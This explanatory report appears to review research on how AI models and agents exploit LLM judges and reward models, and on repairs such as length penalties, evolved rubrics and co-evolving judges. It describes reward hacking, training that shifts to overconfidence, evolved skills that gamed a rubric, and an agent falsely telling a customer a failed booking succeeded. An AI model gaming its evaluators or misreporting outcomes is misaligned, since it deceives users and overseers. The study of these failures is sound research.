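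Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview. LeCun also said he had barely been involved in the language-model project since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

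The case shows that tuning a model for human voters can greatly improve its rank. It is weaker evidence of exploitation, because the votes do not record whether the experimental version's answers were less accurate or less useful. Human voters also differ from a fixed judge because different people vote over time, and they can tire of emoticons.

### Deliberate choices and missing checks

Meta deliberately tuned its model for chat. Developers who entered AlpacaEval could read about its length bias, and Wahi's optimizer received the judge's verdicts on failed cases. In all three settings, a developer or an optimizer could introduce a trait because it was likely to score well. A trait's spread therefore does not show how much selection contributed, or whether selection acting on random changes would have produced it.

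Several causes also act together. Answers might grow longer because a leaderboard favours length, because developers share training data or because users ask for detail. The 2024 length correction offers a rough test, since it should have made exploiting length less rewarding. Of the five best ordinary entries in December 2024, four had corrected and uncorrected scores within about three points of each other, and the correction raised the fifth's score by nearly eight points, so none of them owed its position to length. However, these entries were ranked by corrected score, so models that depended on length would have dropped out of the top five even if developers had changed nothing.

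A hidden check would be more informative, but leaderboards seldom provide one, and they often omit losing candidates. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the scores of all private versions. If companies also released the rejected versions, researchers could test whether the winners were more accurate or only more popular with voters.

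## Whether changing the judge helps

AlpacaEval's length correction dealt with one known bias but created a new loophole. Other repairs change more of what the judge rewards. Developers can rewrite a judge's criteria, fit a judge to cases with known outcomes, or keep updating it while the candidates evolve. A panel of judges or the commit-first rule changes only how developers use the judge.

### Correcting one bias

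The simplest repair is to subtract a penalty for the feature that the judge overrates. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with the reward

R(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens in y) / 100,

where R is the score from Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model with the hidden preference for triple spacing. They ran the training four times at each of three values of λ.

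| Measure after training | λ = 0 (no penalty) | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated in trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The length penalty shortened the answers, but the model became less accurate and more confident on open questions. Accuracy and confidence barely changed in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Once extra length no longer raises the reward, training exploits another feature that the reward model overrates. They think that feature was confidence, because reward models tend to give lower scores to hedged answers and a length penalty discourages hedging.

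The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 of them because accuracy fell. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's bias toward confidence drove the change, or whether the trained model refused more questions. The size of the harm is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. An earlier study they cite applied the same kind of penalty to three other models and found excessive refusals late in training, so the side effect may differ from model to model.

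### Testing a correction on the answers that selection produces

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of test answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a check can't distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, using a simple case in which

score = length + confidence + quality.

Training raises the score but penalizes the model for moving away from its original answers, and β is the strength of that penalty. The average of each feature then rises by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Taking length out of the score therefore changes average confidence and average quality by

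−Cov(length, confidence) / β and −Cov(length, quality) / β.

These are the covariances in the answers the model writes before training, and they can differ from those in the test set. The next table adapts the four cases in the proof, with β equal to 1. In every case the three features are uncorrelated in the test set, so all four corrections look identical there, even to someone who knows the true quality of every test answer.

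| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend selecting or training with the corrected score, starting from at least two different models, and then measuring the answers' correctness, length, confidence and flattery of the user. They reviewed 30 published studies of bias corrections, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Even the recommended test can only rule out a shift to features it measures.

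They also tested a length correction published in 2025, which fits a curve to reward against length across all answers, then subtracts the curve from the reward. Llama-3.2-1B wrote 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, and each of five reward models selected the one it scored highest. The figures below are the average absolute correlation between reward and length.

| Correlation measured across | Before correction | After correction |
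|---|---|---|
| Answers to all prompts together | 0.316 | 0.037 |
| Answers to the same prompt | 0.103 | 0.116 |

Best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the correlation became slightly stronger after the correction. This is true even though the first row suggests that the correction nearly eliminated the bias.

For example, suppose essays average 400 words and a score of 4, factual answers average 100 words and a score of 2, and length makes no difference to scores within either group. The correction subtracts about 2 points per 300 words, so an essay 75 words longer than its rival loses half a point, even though the extra length had not raised its score. The data fit this explanation, since four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt after the correction, compared with one before it. On school maths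 problems the error went the other way, and all five ended up favouring longer answers.

The failed correction did little damage. Its choices won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons with the answers picked by the uncorrected reward models, and average accuracy in maths fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. A second correction, from *One Bias After Another*, did better. It compares long and short answers to the same prompt, as selection does, and it weakened the AlpacaEval correlation for all five reward models. Three of the researchers had also developed that correction, so an independent test would be useful.

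### Limiting how far a bias can move the scores

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, don't try to remove biases. They limit how far a bias can move the scores. Their method alters the judged material in ways that should not matter, such as reformatting an answer, and measures the typical change in the scores, Δ. It then shrinks all the scores towards a central value and adds a little random noise. The adjusted scores M satisfy

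P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ,

where D is the set of answers, D′ is the same set with one answer altered, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between the two lists of scores. With τ at 0.5 and δ at 0.01, an alteration moves the scores by more than half a point at most 1% of the time.

The guarantee requires τ to be greater than Δ√(2/δ), so in this case Δ must be below 0.035. If a judge's Δ is 0.2, the method has to shrink the differences between scores to less than 18% of their original size. This shrinking provides the guarantee, since the proof only sets an upper limit on the noise and the result would hold without any.

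This makes the method a poor defence against selection for judge-exploiting traits. If every score moves the same fraction of the way towards the centre, the ranking stays the same, so a system that keeps the top half would keep the same candidates unless the noise reorders some of them. The compressed scores are more useful as a warning that a narrow lead may come from bias.

The guarantee also covers only one fixed set of answers and one chosen kind of alteration. It covers an unknown bias only if that bias moves the scores no more than the measured biases do. A spreading trait changes many answers at once, and each new generation is a new set that needs its own measurement. Feuer and colleagues make no claim about accuracy. On Arena-Hard, the adjusted scores of four judges correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings, but those rankings contained the biases too.

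### Rewriting the judge's criteria

Known outcomes can help identify which signs of success a judge should trust. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricForge, which evolves the judge's written rubric while keeping the judge model unchanged.

RubricForge starts with a general-purpose rubric. The judge applies it to records of agents' work whose true outcomes are known. A model then reads the records the judge got wrong, along with their outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible evidence of success or failure. A new version joins the pool of rubrics if it agrees with the outcomes of a separate set of records at least as well as the best version so far. At the end, RubricForge freezes the best rubric, and the judge uses it to score new records without seeing their outcomes.

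The main test used simulated customer-service conversations, with Qwen2.5-7B as both agent and judge. Quinn and colleagues used 85 labelled records to rewrite the rubric and 26 to choose between versions of it. The results on 62 new records, 52 of them failures, were as follows.

| Judge's instructions | Failures accepted (of 52) | Successes accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| General rubric | 9 | 2 |
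| General rubric plus four labelled examples | 17 | 3 |
| Evolved rubric | 6 | 2 |

The false-positive rate fell by about a third, from 17.3% to 11.5%, although Quinn and colleagues describe the drop as roughly half. In one of the three cases that only the evolved rubric caught, the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded after the booking system returned the error "payment amount does not add up". The second row shows that labels can do harm if developers only paste them into the prompt.

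The improvement is small and uncertain. Three disagreements that all go the same way could easily be chance (p = 0.248). On records from a simulated shop, the evolved rubric accepted 22 of 47 failures and the general one accepted 23. With the evolved rubric, a real success was only 8.5 percentage points more likely to pass than a failure, up from 2.7 with the general one. Selection by a judge this weak would favor real successes only slightly.

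Quinn and colleagues did not use the rubric to select agents. One of its five criteria is clear communication with the customer, which an agent can provide even if it fails the task. Selecting agents by rubric score might make clear communication more common among failing agents, and they would keep earning credit for it under the frozen rubric.

### Fitting a judge to labelled cases and freezing it

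JET rewrites the judge's code as well as its instructions. The code extracts evidence from the record of a shopping attempt, gets an assessment from a language model and adjusts the score. Teng and colleagues used records from 500 clothing tasks to develop the judge and 300 more to choose the final version. They then froze that version and used it to evolve programs that shop for garden, beauty, electronic and grocery products.

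The next table gives the programs' average true reward, from 0 to 1, on tasks not used in the evolution. Each figure is the average of five runs of 40 rounds.

| Starting program | Judge with a fixed rubric | Evolved judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unevolved | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Already evolved on clothing | 0.67 | 0.70 |

In runs that started from the unevolved program, the share of perfect purchases was 37.2% with the fixed rubric and 50.6% with the evolved judge. Most of this gain came from better candidates, which the evolved judge's scores and comments helped produce, rather than from better choices among the same candidates. On the tasks used during evolution, perfect choices among the programs that evolved under the fixed rubric would have raised their reward only from 0.697 to 0.705, while the programs that evolved under the evolved judge reached 0.780.

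The judge was less accurate on the new goods. Its average error was 0.117 on clothing, 0.168 on programs evolved under the fixed rubric and 0.184 on programs evolved under its own guidance. The rise from 0.168 to 0.184 may mean that programs had begun to exploit the judge, but the two groups also differ in how well they shop. The true reward rose despite any exploitation, and the judge's final choice was the best available program in every run.

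JET's success depends on a scoring rule that stays the same for all goods. The judge's code predicted rewards slightly better without the language model's assessment, both on clothing and on the new goods, so the code had evidently captured much of the shop's scoring formula. Teng and colleagues note that they did not test tasks with different criteria or tasks whose outcome does not show in the record. A judge fitted to market reports in one industry might therefore transfer to another if accuracy means the same in both, but JET gives no reason to expect the judge to recognise accuracy from the text alone.

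### A judge that changes with the candidates

A confident tone can predict accuracy when developers first fit a judge, then stop predicting it once careless agents adopt the same tone. Refitting the judge to a new sample of reports that have been checked for accuracy can correct this. Retraining it on the agents that survived selection would instead strengthen its preference for confidence, because that preference helped select them, and could lead to runaway selection for confidence.

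Existing methods use different evidence to make updates. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* uses no human labels. It rewards its rubric writer when the criteria lead a small frozen judge to correctly rank two answers from the model in training. If the supposedly better answers tend to be more confident, the criteria can come to favour confidence. *DecoEvo* addresses another danger: when rubric updates are chosen by the candidates' total score, that score can rise because the rubric has become easier to satisfy. It ignores the score and chooses updates by how well the rubric covers the task's requirements and separates different answers.

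In *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the judge is a combination of small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. The combination evolves to agree with a reference set of ten items and with the consensus on unlabelled outputs. An audit compares the result with the anchor, a further set of items held out from this process. The detectors evolve together with a library of skills in a system called Double Ratchet.

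The researchers compared Double Ratchet with the same skill library guided by true results or, where those weren't available, by the best available rubric. On programming, database queries and report writing, Double Ratchet achieved 88% to 110% of that library's improvement on held-out tasks. When they removed the safeguards that tie the detectors to the anchor, the detectors evolved into a test that no longer measured anything useful.

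Despite the safeguards, skills evolved that gamed the rubric for report writing, and a judge outside the process caught them. The team added one detector to fix the problem. A judge that knew the task then preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner. This is encouraging, but that judge was also a model and may be biased toward the evolved style.

An update can also replace one bias with its opposite. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that evolves AI writers and reviewers of research papers together. A reviewer from an earlier method with a fixed evaluator accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. In the new system, each replacement reviewer earns extra reward for rejecting AI-written papers that its predecessor accepted, whatever their merit. This corrected the favouritism, but the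 new reviewers became harsh towards AI writing in general, and the best of them was less accurate overall than the earlier, lenient one.

Updating the evaluator worked better for mathematical proofs. The same system produced a grader that was more accurate than those from the fixed-evaluator method on a benchmark of olympiad proofs, and its search used a third of the resources. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) also reports better results on four agent benchmarks from updating the agent and its grader in turn than from keeping the grader fixed.

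### What the repairs cost

| Repair | Labelled cases used | Are scores comparable between generations? | Source of truth outside the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | None | Yes, if the penalty stays fixed | None, so side effects need a separate check |
| Bias-bounded evaluation | None | Each generation needs a new measurement | None |
| RubricForge | 111 records | Yes, once the rubric is frozen | Final state of the customer database |
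| JET | Records from 800 tasks | Yes, once the judge is frozen | The shop's reward for clothing |
| Double Ratchet | 10 reference items, plus the anchor | No, because the detectors change | The reference items and the anchor |

Labels are easy to get when a simulated shop or database supplies them, but open-ended work needs human raters, who often disagree. In *GrowLoop* (2026), which evolves a rubric for judging conversations, three experts independently rated 712 answers as fatal, poor or good. They reached consensus on only 364 (51.1%), so each usable label took about six ratings.

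Changing the judge also makes it harder to see progress. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports that in the Red Queen system, the evaluation gets harder as the agent gets better. A flat score could then mean steady improvement, and a rising one could mean that the judge has become more lenient. A blog post on tianpan.co (2026) suggests running the old and new judges side by side for a week or two. If the new judge scores the same outputs 7 points lower on average, a drop from 90 to 83 reflects the change of judge rather than worse work.

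This conversion assumes that the difference between the judges is the same for every agent. In the blog's own example, the judges differ mostly in how they grade hedging, so agents that hedge more would need a larger adjustment. Li's coding judges also made more mistakes in favour of better agents. Having both judges score every generation would avoid the conversion but would not show which judge was right.

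Developers need a source of truth outside the judge for that. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a case study of a data-analysis agent, concludes that only comparison with human labels can separate the agent's errors from the grader's.

A small reference set can guide updates, as in Double Ratchet, but it can't measure a judge's error rate precisely. If five of ten reference items are bad and the judge rejects all five, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Above that rate, Ratchet's rule stops removing even skills that always fail. Showing that the rate is below 10%, at the same confidence, would require the judge to reject all of 29 bad items. Those items would also have to come from the current candidates, because a judge that catches an early generation's mistakes may miss those of a later one.
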